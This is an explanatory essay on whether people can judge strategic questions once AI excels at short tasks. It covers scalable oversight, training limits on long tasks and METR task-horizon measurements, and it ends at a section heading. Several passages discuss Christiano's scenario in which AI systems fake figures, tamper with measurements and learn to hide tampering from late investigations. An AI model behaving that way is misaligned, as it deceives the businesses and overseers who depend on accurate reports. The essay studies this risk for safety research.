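# Short-horizon AI expertise and human judgement of big-picture questions

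## The argument and the terms it uses

Some AI safety researchers think people will still be able to judge large strategic questions after AI systems have overtaken them at most well-defined work. They observe that AI performs best relative to people on short tasks whose results someone can evaluate soon afterwards, such as fixing a bug, and worst on questions about priorities and distant consequences. A *short-horizon AI* is one with this pattern of strengths and weaknesses. A *big-picture question* is one about strategy, priorities or long-range consequences whose answer nobody can test soon after giving it. The researchers hope people can split such questions into smaller ones, check the answers to those with AI help, and combine the results, so that they never have to rely on an AI's judgement of the whole question.

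This matters for *scalable oversight*, methods people use to supervise AI work that they could not evaluate unaided. Running a program often shows within minutes whether it works, but there is no comparable test for a ten-year plan. Whoever asked for the plan has to decide whether to follow it long before the results come in.

A coastal city that is running short of water might have to decide whether to commit to a desalination plant that takes eight years to build and must then serve for thirty. An AI could write the council a fluent report in an afternoon, but the council would find out only gradually, over the next thirty-eight years, whether the report was right.

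In full, the argument has five premises:

1. AI's lead over people shrinks as tasks get longer.
2. Big-picture questions split into *checkable pieces*, meaning parts whose answers a person, with or without AI help, can verify at reasonable cost.
3. People with AI help do check those pieces reliably.
4. People can choose the right pieces and combine the answers well.
5. All of this stays true for long enough to matter.

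Premises 2 and 3 are easy to confuse. Premise 2 is about whether the question can be tested. There is a test for how much electricity the plant's equipment uses per cubic metre of water, but perhaps not for how many people will live in the city in 2050. Premise 3 is about the checkers, who may be rushed or too ready to believe a good explanation, and whose help comes from the same kind of system they are checking.

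Premise 4 covers both decomposition and aggregation. *Decomposition* is splitting a question into smaller questions whose answers people then combine to answer the original question. *Aggregation* is combining those answers, which includes deciding how much each one counts and how far they depend on one another. For example, the price of electricity affects both the cost of running the plant and the cost of pumping water in from another region, so a council that treated the two estimates as independent would go wrong even if each was sound.

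Premise 1 matters less to the argument than being listed first suggests. If AI were equally far ahead on tasks of every length, people could still supervise it as long as checking work stayed much easier than producing it. And if premise 1 is true, it shows only that AI's lead is smaller on long-horizon questions, which people might still be bad at.

### Where the argument comes from

Much of this argument comes from *AI will change the world, but won't take it over...* (2022), by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman. They argued against the loss-of-control scenario, in which AI systems with long-term goals of their own overpower humanity. They classified both human jobs and AI systems by their goals. A software developer or an engineer makes a product that others can evaluate on its own merits, whereas the head of a company or a country sets a strategy that nobody can assess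 with confidence until someone has carried it out. They use *short-term AI* for systems with goals like the engineer's, such as winning a game of chess or picking the shares that will return most next week, and *long-term AI* for systems with goals like maximising a company's value over the next decade. These labels describe a system's goals, while "short-horizon AI" describes its abilities, so a system with a long-term goal could still be poor at long-range planning.

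Barak and Edelman granted for the sake of argument that AI will one day far outperform today's people in many fields and that someone will build long-term AI, but they denied that humans would therefore lose control. In their view, the relevant contest is between long-term AI and people assisted by short-term AI. To win, long-term AI would have to be so much more useful in several key domains that nobody relying on short-term AI could compete. They imagined two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other with no people, and doubted that the all-AI firm would have much of an advantage.

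The doubt rests on a contrast between two ways of using AI at the top of a company. In the "AI advisor" model, an AI simulates the effects of possible decisions and perhaps suggests some, and people make the decision and evaluate the results. Each suggestion comes with an explanation of how it would improve some measure that people understand, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share. In the "AI CEO" model, the AI picks an entire strategy. The individual steps need not make progress on any measurable goal, no short explanation can show why the strategy is good, and the benefits arrive only if the company sticks with it, so the board has to follow blindly. Barak and Edelman compared this to a chess engine that gives up its queen for reasons that only an enormous tree of moves and countermoves could explain. They saw little or no evidence that such strategies work in the real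 world, which they considered too unpredictable, and they noted that short, gradable work also suits the way developers train AI. They called it plausible that an AI advisor would help with high-level strategy, but saw much stronger evidence that AI would help with low-level decisions once people had set the strategy.

The AI advisor comes close to premises 2 to 4, with the explained measure as the checkable piece. In the discussion on the forum LessWrong, Barak illustrated this with a company whose leaders want to maximise profit ten years from now. The leaders chart a strategy and turn it into concrete goals with simple metrics, such as how fast a web page loads or how many visitors click on an advertisement. Different AIs then propose a feature, write the code, test it, release it and evaluate the release. Each AI has its own training objective, and some of the objectives conflict on purpose,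 as when the testing AI scores by finding bugs and the coding AI by leaving none to find. This is a sensible way to run a software project, but it divides only the work of carrying out the strategy. The leaders still choose the strategy as a whole, and that choice can be wrong even if there are good metrics at every level below it. Similarly, the city could have excellent checks on a plant's pumps, contracts and construction schedule even if ordering the plant was a mistake.

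Barak and Edelman had little need of premise 5. They expected the unpredictability of the world to limit foresight, and that limit stays the same as AI improves. Someone who accepts premise 1 only because present systems are bad at long tasks has a weaker claim, which will no longer hold once the systems get better. Unpredictability also limits people, so it is a reason to think that AI will not be much better than people at long-range strategy, but it does not show that people are good at it.

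The essay's practical recommendation was to build AI with short horizons. Matthew van der Merwe and Pablo Stafforini, who summarised the essay in their newsletter *Future Matters*, took it to recommend less work on alignment in general and more on developing short-horizon systems. MONA, a training method discussed in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2025), is a later, related idea. Under MONA, the training process does not pass future rewards back to the current action, so the system gains nothing from a scheme that would be rewarded several steps later, though it can still cheat within a single step.

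The most detailed criticism in the LessWrong thread appears to be by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. Edelman replied by asking whether its scenario was the one the critic had already described in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which is a post by Christiano. Christiano accepted much of the argument, including that deliberately focusing on narrow systems, which pursue scoped short-term goals, could significantly postpone the point at which alignment failures become fatal, "though not indefinitely".

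Christiano worried about what commercial pressure would do to short-term systems. Suppose a business trains an AI to write code. It can grade the code and the AI's stated reasons without running anything, or it can run the code and see what users report in the first hour. Grading by results is extremely useful, so businesses will tend towards it. But a system that learns to produce good measured results will also learn to interfere with the measurements. If the business trains against each case of tampering it discovers, the system may stop tampering, or it may tamper only where nobody will find out. In the second case, it has acquired a goal that concerns what happens long after the task is over. Edelman replied that companies would have to ignore the very problem under discussion, and that the AI would have to hide its tampering almost without fail. Neither had experimental evidence. Still,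 Christiano's scenario starts with an AI that excels only at short tasks, not a superhuman strategist, and it undermines the checking that premise 3 relies on.

### Three meanings of "long-horizon"

Writers on this subject use "long-horizon" for three different quantities. The first is the amount of work in a task. An AI's *task horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The second is *feedback delay*, the time between an action or judgement and when anyone can tell whether it was right. The term also sometimes refers to how far in the future the thing being judged lies.

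All three are large for the desalination plant: a team of analysts needs months to do the work, the plant won't deliver any water for at least eight years, and the judgement reaches thirty-eight years ahead. In other cases, some may be large and others small.

A mathematician may spend a year writing out a proof in a formal language, but a computer accepts or rejects the finished proof within minutes, and the theorem is not about the future.

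A radiologist takes a few minutes to decide whether a small spot on a lung scan is cancer. The question is about the patient's body today, but it may take a year of follow-up scans to learn whether the decision was right.

Barak and Edelman themselves give an example of distance without delay. A bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can test the stability of a design before anyone builds it, using standard measures of load-bearing. The calculation for a simple footbridge might take a day.

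Defenders of the five premises would like as many questions as possible to resemble the bridge, where a trusted test stands in for an outcome that nobody can wait for. Barak and Edelman acknowledged that an AI trained against such a test may learn to score well in ways that have little to do with a sound bridge, but they expected standard techniques to keep this in check. The city has trusted tests for membranes and pumps, but none for rainfall or the demand for water in thirty years.

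The three meanings have already caused confusion. Sam Marks, another participant in the thread, described an AI whose job is to write a plan that would lead to long-term profit. He called this a short-term goal, since developers could train the system to imitate plans that people had written. Edelman called it a long-term goal, because long-term results determine whether the plan succeeds. They were referring to different time spans. The AI writes the plan quickly and gets immediate feedback on how well it imitates human ones, while the profits are years away. Edelman eventually said such a system might be "an interesting middle ground", because its reward depends on predicted consequences instead of actual ones. A city council that grades reports by how convincing they seem similarly doesn't base its grades on actual consequences.

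Barak and Edelman assign horizons to whole professions, which also causes problems. A reader of the essay objected that science depends on long programmes, and cited Richard Hamilton's outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology. The outline's usefulness was far from obvious until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. The reader has a point, because referees could check each paper along the way in months, but whether the programme was worth pursuing stayed open for about two decades. The reader also remarked that many politicians think only as far as the next election.

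Short tasks can also be hard to check. Vanessa Kosoy argued that people may find even short-term goals hard to specify, which makes it harder for them to empower themselves with short-term AI. She asked how anyone would verify that a set of biological security measures is foolproof. Barak replied, using computer security as his example, that defenders can hold their own in their existing cat-and-mouse game with attackers without perfect verification. That may be enough for a contest between two sides, but it is less reassuring to someone who has to decide whether a particular answer is right. A *fuzzy task* is one that has no clear criteria of success and on which competent experts may disagree, regardless of how long it takes.

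### Comparative and absolute advantage

Barak and Edelman wrote that AI would not have a "competitive advantage" in long-range strategy, meaning that it would not outperform people who have AI help. Christiano agreed that AI will tend to do short, well-scoped work, but used the phrase "comparative advantage", which has a narrower meaning in economics. A party has an *absolute advantage* in a task if it is better at it than others are. It has a *comparative advantage* if it gives up the least other work by doing the task, which can be true even if it is much worse at the task.

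An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose an AI and a person can each spend an hour either reviewing code or assessing strategies.

| | Code reviews per hour | Strategy assessments per hour | Reviews given up per assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

The AI has the absolute advantage in both tasks, since it is 100 times faster at code review and 20 times faster at strategy. But an assessment takes the AI as long as ten reviews and the person only as long as two, so the person has the comparative advantage in strategy. If the person moves one hour from reviewing to strategy, the pair lose one review and gain half an assessment. The AI can then do half an assessment less and use the three minutes this frees to do five reviews. The pair end up with as many assessments as before and four more reviews.

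The person can have a comparative advantage in strategy even if their assessments are often wrong. Suppose 90% of the AI's assessments are sound, but only 60% of the person's are. The AI then produces nine sound assessments an hour and gives up about eleven code reviews for each, while the person produces 0.3 an hour and gives up just over three reviews for each. The person still has the comparative advantage in strategy, but a city that relied on them would get bad advice four times in ten. The calculation also assumes that AI hours are scarce. If the city could run as many copies of the AI as it liked at almost no cost, assigning strategy to the AI would mean giving up hardly any code reviews, and the case for leaving strategy to the person would disappear.

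Comparative advantage therefore determines who should spend their limited time on what. Oversight depends on whether the overseer's judgement is sound, which no division of labour can establish. The overseer does not need an absolute advantage either, since people often find flaws in plans they could not have written. Barak and Edelman relied on a related theme of theoretical computer science, that verifying a solution is easier than finding one. The council needs a good chance of catching a bad recommendation before it signs the contract.

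## Why AI skill is greatest on short tasks

Barak and Edelman expected AI's lead to shrink on longer tasks mainly because the world is unpredictable. Current training methods also favour short tasks, though this effect may fade when those methods change.

Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In *pre-training*, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, and is given the correct answer after every prediction. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, and the training process makes whatever it did in successful attempts more likely. AI agents, which carry out many actions, such as running commands on a computer, owe much of their skill to this second stage. Long tasks are harder to train on this way because the reward comes late, each attempt takes a lot of computation, and few have an automatic grader.

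### A single reward at the end

In the basic set-up, which *Harnessing Uncertainty* (2025) states formally, the reward is zero at every step before the last, where it is 1 for success or 0 for failure. If a 200-step attempt fails, the final zero doesn't show which step caused the failure. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Exploration is also a problem, since the model has to reach a success by chance before there is anything to reinforce.

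*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) describes two common ways for agents to get stuck. They try actions whose preconditions do not hold, or they repeat a few actions that achieve nothing. If an agent has a 1% chance of getting stuck at each step and never recovers, the share of attempts that get through *H* steps is 0.99 to the power *H*.

| Steps | Attempts that succeed | Most that one result can teach |
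|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.46 bits |
| 69 | 50% | 1 bit |
| 100 | 37% | 0.95 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.0007 bits |

The last column shows the average information in a pass or fail result. A result that is equally likely to be a pass or a fail carries one bit, while a failure that was almost certain carries almost no information. At 1,000 steps, the developer needs about 23,000 attempts for each success.

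Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, proved a more general version. They considered a task with *n* intermediate results, each of which the model reaches with probability *p* once it has the earlier ones. If only the final answer is rewarded, the signal-to-noise ratio of each training update shrinks in proportion to *p* to the power *n*/2. Averaging over more attempts improves the ratio only by the square root of their number, so the number of attempts needed grows as 1/*p*ⁿ, exponentially with the length of the task. One of their simulated tasks took more than 12 million attempts to produce a single success.

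By the same arithmetic, the obstacle can disappear quickly. If the chance of a dead end falls from 1% to 0.5% per step, the success rate at 1,000 steps rises about 150-fold, to 0.7%. If the chance falls to 0.1%, the success rate is 37%. Developers can therefore use short tasks to improve performance on single steps, which makes much longer tasks trainable.

Agents can also learn to recover from mistakes, so that a wrong step delays them but doesn't end the attempt. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, classified failed attempts by two OpenAI models. A 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating failed actions in 12 of 31 failures, while the later o1 did so in 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 cases, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The two sets of failures aren't directly comparable, because o1 solved more tasks and so its failures came from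 harder ones.

### The cost of each attempt

In thirty days, one copy of a model can make 8,640 attempts at a five-minute task but only 60 at a twelve-hour task. Developers can run many copies at once, but they have to pay for each one and still wait half a day for results before each update to the model.

*KLong* (2026), a paper on training agents for extremely long tasks, reports that a full task can take more than twelve hours, which makes reinforcement learning on complete attempts infeasible. Its method stops each attempt at a time limit, has another model grade the unfinished code against a detailed rubric, and raises the limit in stages.

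In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord estimated how much less information a model gets from reinforcement learning than from pre-training. In pre-training, a model can learn at most about 16 bits per token early on and perhaps 3 bits towards the end. In reinforcement learning on hard reasoning problems, it may generate over 10,000 tokens before receiving a single pass or fail, which carries at most one bit. Ord guessed that an attempt at a task that takes a skilled person an hour and a half uses about a million tokens. On these figures, the maximum a model could learn from the same amount of computing is on the order of a million times lower than in pre-training. He quoted the software developer Steve Newman, who said that month-long projects would yield "one bit of learning per month".

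These are upper limits on learning, as Ord acknowledged. One bit of information about whether a plan worked may be worth more than many bits about the wording of a hasty internet comment. Developers can also raise the limit by giving partial credit. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to a related essay by Ord, calls the data on scaling up reinforcement learning thin and points out that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast.

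In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra had already used the same idea to forecast how much computation it would take to train AI capable of transforming the economy. A task's *horizon length*, in her report, is roughly how much experience a model must go through, on average, before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. She estimated the training computation by multiplying the computation the model uses per second of experience by the horizon length and by the number of training examples it needs. If the other two factors stay the same, a horizon of one day requires 86,400 times as much computation as a horizon of one second. Her scenarios used horizons ranging from seconds to years, and the choice among them changed the forecast a great deal.

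Cotra's horizon length depends on how long it takes to get useful feedback, so a long task with frequent feedback can have a short horizon. Kwa and colleagues list her report among the forerunners of their task horizon, but the two measures can differ widely. Pre-training gives feedback at every token, and models that got most of their knowledge this way can now do software tasks that take people hours. This suggests that the relevant horizon length for such tasks was much shorter than the tasks themselves.

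### What a program can grade

Reinforcement learning needs far more grades than people could give, so developers prefer tasks that a program can grade, such as code with tests or a maths problem with a known numerical answer. Most of these tasks are short or precisely specified. Some very long software tasks are easy to grade too, so length alone does not prevent automatic grading. The city's thirty-year water plan is hard to grade because nobody can write a test for it.

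If grading is the main cause, AI's advantage should be concentrated in tasks with a clear test, whatever their length. Kwa and colleagues found some support for this. The agents they tested struggled when tasks lacked clear feedback loops or required them to look for relevant information. At a given task length, the agents also did worse on "messier" tasks, those with more of the complications of real work. But a program could score every task in the study, even the messy ones, so none was like the water plan.

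In the LessWrong discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, a commenter guessed that AI's task horizon would double every three to four months on well-defined tasks, which developers can use for reinforcement learning, and every seven months on more realistic ones. That would widen the gap between the two kinds of task. But Kwa and colleagues had found that AI improved at similar rates on their messier and cleaner tasks over the period they studied.

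### RE-Bench and later comparisons

The best-known evidence that people gain on AI when both have more time comes from RE-Bench, which Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues published in 2024. It has seven tasks in machine-learning research engineering, each designed for about eight hours of work and scored by a program. The researchers compared the scores of AI agents and human experts on these tasks at different time budgets. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025) reports that the best AI systems scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the AI when both had 32 hours. The 32 hours were a total over several attempts, so the result is weak evidence of anyone's ability to sustain a single long piece of work.

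AI's early lead may also come less from training than from reading speed. Tristan Hume, a lead on the performance optimisation team at the AI company Anthropic, noticed that people taking a similar two-hour test typically spend half the time understanding the problem before improving anything. An AI reads the same material in moments. Part of the crossover in RE-Bench could come from people getting past this fixed start-up time.

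Models have since caught up with the experts' eight-hour results. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page gives success rates from published logs of later runs, counting a run as a success if the agent reached the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 3% of its runs, o3 in 19%, GPT-5 in 38%, Claude Opus 4.5 in 62%, and Claude Opus 4.6, released about a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in 97%. These figures cover only seven tasks, a small sample, and do not repeat the 32-hour comparison.

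Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* gives a later comparison with longer time budgets. Anthropic asked job applicants to make a program run in as few clock cycles as possible on a simulated chip. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 1,790 cycles in a casual session, about the same as the best human result within two hours. In a set-up that let it use more computing, it reached 1,579 cycles after two hours and 1,487 after eleven and a half. With an improved set-up, it reached 1,363 after many hours. The fastest solution from a person with unlimited time was still substantially better, though Anthropic has not published the number.

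The latest model in this comparison is Opus 4.5, so humans may have since lost their lead. A personal blog post, *Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test*, reports that the later model GPT-5.4 reached 1,523 cycles in around two hours.

During the casual session, Opus 4.5 stopped early because it concluded, as most people do, that the speed of the chip's memory made further progress impossible. When Hume told it what cycle count was achievable, it found the trick that gets around the limit. The model could do the work, but it needed a hint from someone who already knew that a better answer existed, and nobody can give that kind of hint about a new strategic question.

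### Judging the reasoning or the result

When the results of work take years to appear, developers can give *process feedback*, which means judging the reasoning behind the work. This feedback comes sooner, but its quality is limited by the judge's ability. *Outcome feedback* means carrying out the work and seeing what happens. For example, experts could assess the reasoning in a desalination report this week, but outcome feedback would require waiting to see the water supply in thirty years.

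Christiano thought that relying on process feedback might hold an AI back even if it was superhuman only at short tasks, though he did not know by how much. He compared this to managing engineers, where running their code is very helpful, and becomes more helpful as the engineers get better and the manager becomes less able to evaluate their decisions.

Fu and colleagues have since measured something close to it on a small scale. They trained a small language model on artificial maths problems whose answers are a given number of steps from the starting information. One version was rewarded only for the final answer. In another, an AI judge rewarded each part of the reasoning for logical consistency. The researchers' own method used a reference solution to reward each part of an attempt for the new intermediate results it reached.

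| Training signal | 8 links | 16 links | 24 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 13% | 6% | 6% |
| Final answer | 68% | 8% | 9% |
| Judge of the reasoning | 33% | 8% | 8% |
| Reference results reached | 65% | 42% | 19% |

At 8 links, feedback on the reasoning (process feedback) worked much worse than feedback on the answer (outcome feedback). One possible reason is that a step can be valid without helping to reach the answer. At 16 links, neither kind of feedback helped the model much, and only the reference solution produced large gains. On a set of real maths problems, though, models trained on process and outcome feedback did about equally well, at 45% and 44%. The disadvantage of process feedback therefore varies with the task, and none of these experiments tested people as judges.

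### How corrections could lengthen an AI's horizon

Outcome feedback gives an AI a reason to tamper with the measurements. In Christiano's coding example, training against this tampering could give the system a longer-term goal, even if its grasp of long-term planning is only human-level or worse. Months after a release, the business might notice that users are not coming back, find that the system had faked some of the figures, and train on that failure. To get past a similar investigation next time, the system has to consider what people will find out months later. Each round of these late corrections therefore favours systems that take more of the future into account.

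Christiano compared this to overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples without learning what it was supposed to learn from them. It could also happen without any training on the late discoveries. If 95% of systems have short-term goals and 5% have long-term ones, the short-term systems will tamper whenever it benefits them immediately and get caught, and the business will keep the long-term ones. Assuming developers kept using roughly the techniques of the time, he put the chance of tampering becoming a significant problem at 40%, which he called a wild guess.

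Late discoveries are rare, so by the arithmetic above they would teach long-range planning from scratch only slowly. Christiano's mechanism requires the system to already know something about the longer term, which it could learn in pre-training. The mechanism mainly lengthens the horizon of the system's goals. Its long-range planning might remain mediocre while it used its excellent short-range skills to keep people from finding its mistakes.

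Edelman doubted that businesses would ignore the problem, because they would suffer from the tampering themselves, just as they suffer from dishonest employees or shoddy accounts. He contrasted this with carbon emissions, whose harm falls almost entirely on others. Christiano answered that if tampering is common enough to hurt profits, it is usually common enough to fix quickly with more training. Profits would then recover whether the system had become honest or only harder to catch, which answers Edelman's point about incentives.

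Barak suggested separating training from use, so that the system has no stake in how its code performs once the business runs it. That would break the cycle, as long as nobody trained the system on what was discovered later. Christiano expected that a system that behaved differently in use would usually behave worse, and that developers would then want to retrain it. So the separation works only if developers are willing to leave known faults uncorrected or fix them without retraining.

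### The Moon-landing objection

Some critics of the training explanation argue that an AI could do long tasks without practising them, since people reached the Moon without first training on Moon landings. One critic imagined giving an AI $100,000 and promising it a reward if the owner could later withdraw $1 billion from the same account. The owner would wait a year before paying out, while lawyers and accountants looked for foul play. The critic argued that if an AI had to fail at this because such rewards are too rare to train on, then no person could decide to make a billion dollars and succeed either.

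The objection refutes the strong claim that long-range ability requires training on long tasks. Christiano made the related point that language models learn by predicting the next word, yet understand quite well how the world develops over long periods. He expected that understanding to keep improving without any change in the training horizon.

But the people who worked on the Moon landing got feedback along the way. Engineers fired the rocket engines on test stands, astronauts orbited the Moon before anyone tried to land, and thousands of experienced people corrected one another. The programme shows that people can complete a huge project when they can test many of its parts, which is close to premise 2, but not that they can judge a strategy well when no test is available. Some people also set out to make a billion dollars and succeed, but many others try and fail, and it is hard to tell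 how much of the difference is due to skill.

Experiments can test how far training on short tasks carries over to longer ones. Fu and colleagues took maths problems that a model had never solved in sixteen tries and trained two versions of the model on them, one with a limit of 4,000 tokens per attempt and the other with 8,000. When they tested both with 16,000 tokens, the skills carried over, and the 4,000-token version did as well as the other or better. The researchers found that the 8,000-token version had learned to guess at an answer and stop early. The 4,000-token version could never finish within its limit during training, so it was rewarded only for progress. The test limit was two to four times the training limits. Fu and colleagues note that tasks such as long coding projects could require skills to carry over to lengths several orders of magnitude greater than those used in training,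 which they did not test.

Skills may also fail to carry over to other kinds of work. Ord suspects that reinforcement learning produces deep but narrow skill. He cites game-playing systems from the AI company DeepMind, for which training on one Atari game usually made learning another harder. If he is right, an AI could learn to do month-long programming projects but remain weak at setting priorities. The gains on RE-Bench don't show whether he is right, because programming is one of the fields in which companies do most of their reinforcement learning.

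Much recent research tries to turn long tasks into short ones during training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes a growing use of intermediate rewards, including a travel-planning system in which a language model grades each action as well as the final result. In *Depth Before Breadth*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) start training an agent near the end of a successful attempt, where it can already finish reliably, and then move the starting point back step by step. At each stage, the agent only has to reach a situation from which it already knows how to succeed.

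This method and that of Fu and colleagues both start from an existing successful solution. Developers have plenty of those for mathematics and programming. Fu and colleagues suggest that reference solutions could also allow training on work that nobody can verify, since their method needs no other source of reward. For the water plan, a developer could use a respected planner's report as the reference. The AI would then learn to reach the planner's intermediate conclusions, and if the planner had overestimated how much water the city would need, the AI would earn rewards for making the same mistake.

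## How task length is measured and how fast it is growing

Most claims about how long a task AI can handle go back to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues at METR proposed the task horizon to express AI ability in terms of what people can do.

### From timed people to a curve

METR measures a task's length mainly by timing people who complete it. Its task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. For most tasks, METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. It then takes the geometric mean of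 the times from successful attempts, which gives a very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as a two-hour task.

Next, an AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR counts each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for cheating, such as exploiting an error in the scoring program. When the agent succeeds, it is usually several times faster than the human, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent works for two hours.

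METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results for each AI:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the AI's 50% horizon, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, lengthening a task from one hour to two makes as much difference as lengthening it from ten hours to twenty.

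The formula is easier to use when written as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are (*h*/*t*) to the power *β*. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, (16/4) to the power *β* must equal 4, so *β* is 1 and the odds are 16 hours divided by the task's length. The curve then predicts success on 94% of one-hour tasks, 67% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

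The 80% horizon is the relevant figure for someone who needs reliable work, but METR calculates it from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, and two numbers, *h* and *β*, determine that entire curve. An AI's 80% horizon can therefore fall because the AI got better at hard tasks, as METR (2026) acknowledges in a note on the method's limitations. Suppose the model above starts to succeed at more of the longest tasks, and the best fit changes to a 50% horizon of 20 hours and a *β* of 0.8. Its 80% horizon drops from 4 hours to about 3.5, even if it does as well as before on every short task.

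A model can succeed every time on some tasks at its 50% horizon and fail every time on others. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An overseer who could tell these groups apart would know when to rely on the model, but the horizon doesn't show which group a task belongs to.

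METR also counts work as one task only if it is coherent and can't be trivially split into independent parts. A thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, whereas debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems, can be a single long task. This matters for premise 2, that big-picture questions split into checkable pieces. If a year-long question split into independent one-hour pieces, an AI with a horizon of a few hours could answer most of them, though choosing the pieces and combining the answers might still be a long task.

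### Horizons from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

METR published the first five values below in January 2026. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, which she wrote after joining METR. The value for Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a news report on METR's evaluation. Each interval shows where the true value plausibly lies.

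| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min | Before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min–1 h 46 min | Before |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min–3 h 21 min | Before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min–8 h | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min | Before |
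| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 h | 5.3–66 h | After |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 h | 8.5–55 h | After |

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A full 20% reduction would lower Opus 4.5's time horizon from 5 hours 20 minutes to about 4 hours 16 minutes.

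That change is small compared with the intervals. The intervals for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview overlap almost completely, so these measurements cannot show which model is better. The difference between either model and GPT-4 is far too large to be noise.

### How fast the horizon doubles

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of the best models against their release dates and found that the horizons had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, since 2019. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. Later in 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, estimated 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), and Anthropic reported a doubling "roughly every four months" in *When AI builds itself* (2026).

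Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.4 if it doubles every 207 days, 8 if it doubles every four months, and 17 if it doubles every 89 days.

Estimates of how fast task length doubles differ mostly because they cover different periods. In METR's January data, the doubling time is 196 days when measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Growth seems to have sped up, so including earlier years gives a longer doubling time.

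The choice of tasks also affects the estimated trend. METR had just expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, adding some, removing others and repairing many. The new suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. With lower horizons for early models and higher ones for recent models, the estimated trend became steeper. The doubling time since 2024 had been 109 days on the old suite. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things.

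The March correction explains little of the change in doubling time from 89 days to four months. Shortening a horizon by 20% removes about a third of a doubling. Over the nearly two years from the start of 2024 to Opus 4.5, that adds only about four days to the doubling time. The rest of the change presumably comes from differences in the models included, the use of the 80% horizon in one case, and noise. METR published an interval of 107 to 161 days for the trend since 2023 but none for the trend since 2024, which is based on fewer models.

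Human time may also be an inconsistent measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

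The best models crossed most of that easy stretch between GPT-4 and the end of 2024, so some of the rapid growth since 2024 could come from the tasks. But growth stayed fast afterwards. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of 40 minutes for o1, released in December 2024. Fourteen months later, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, which implies a doubling time of 3.4 months. Even if its true horizon was at the bottom of the interval, 5.3 hours, the doubling time would be 4.7 months, still well below seven months.

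A different measure also suggests that progress has sped up. In a November 2026 investigation of AI development at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's index of benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The index covers only Anthropic's models and does not measure task horizons.

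### Why the measurements have reached a ceiling

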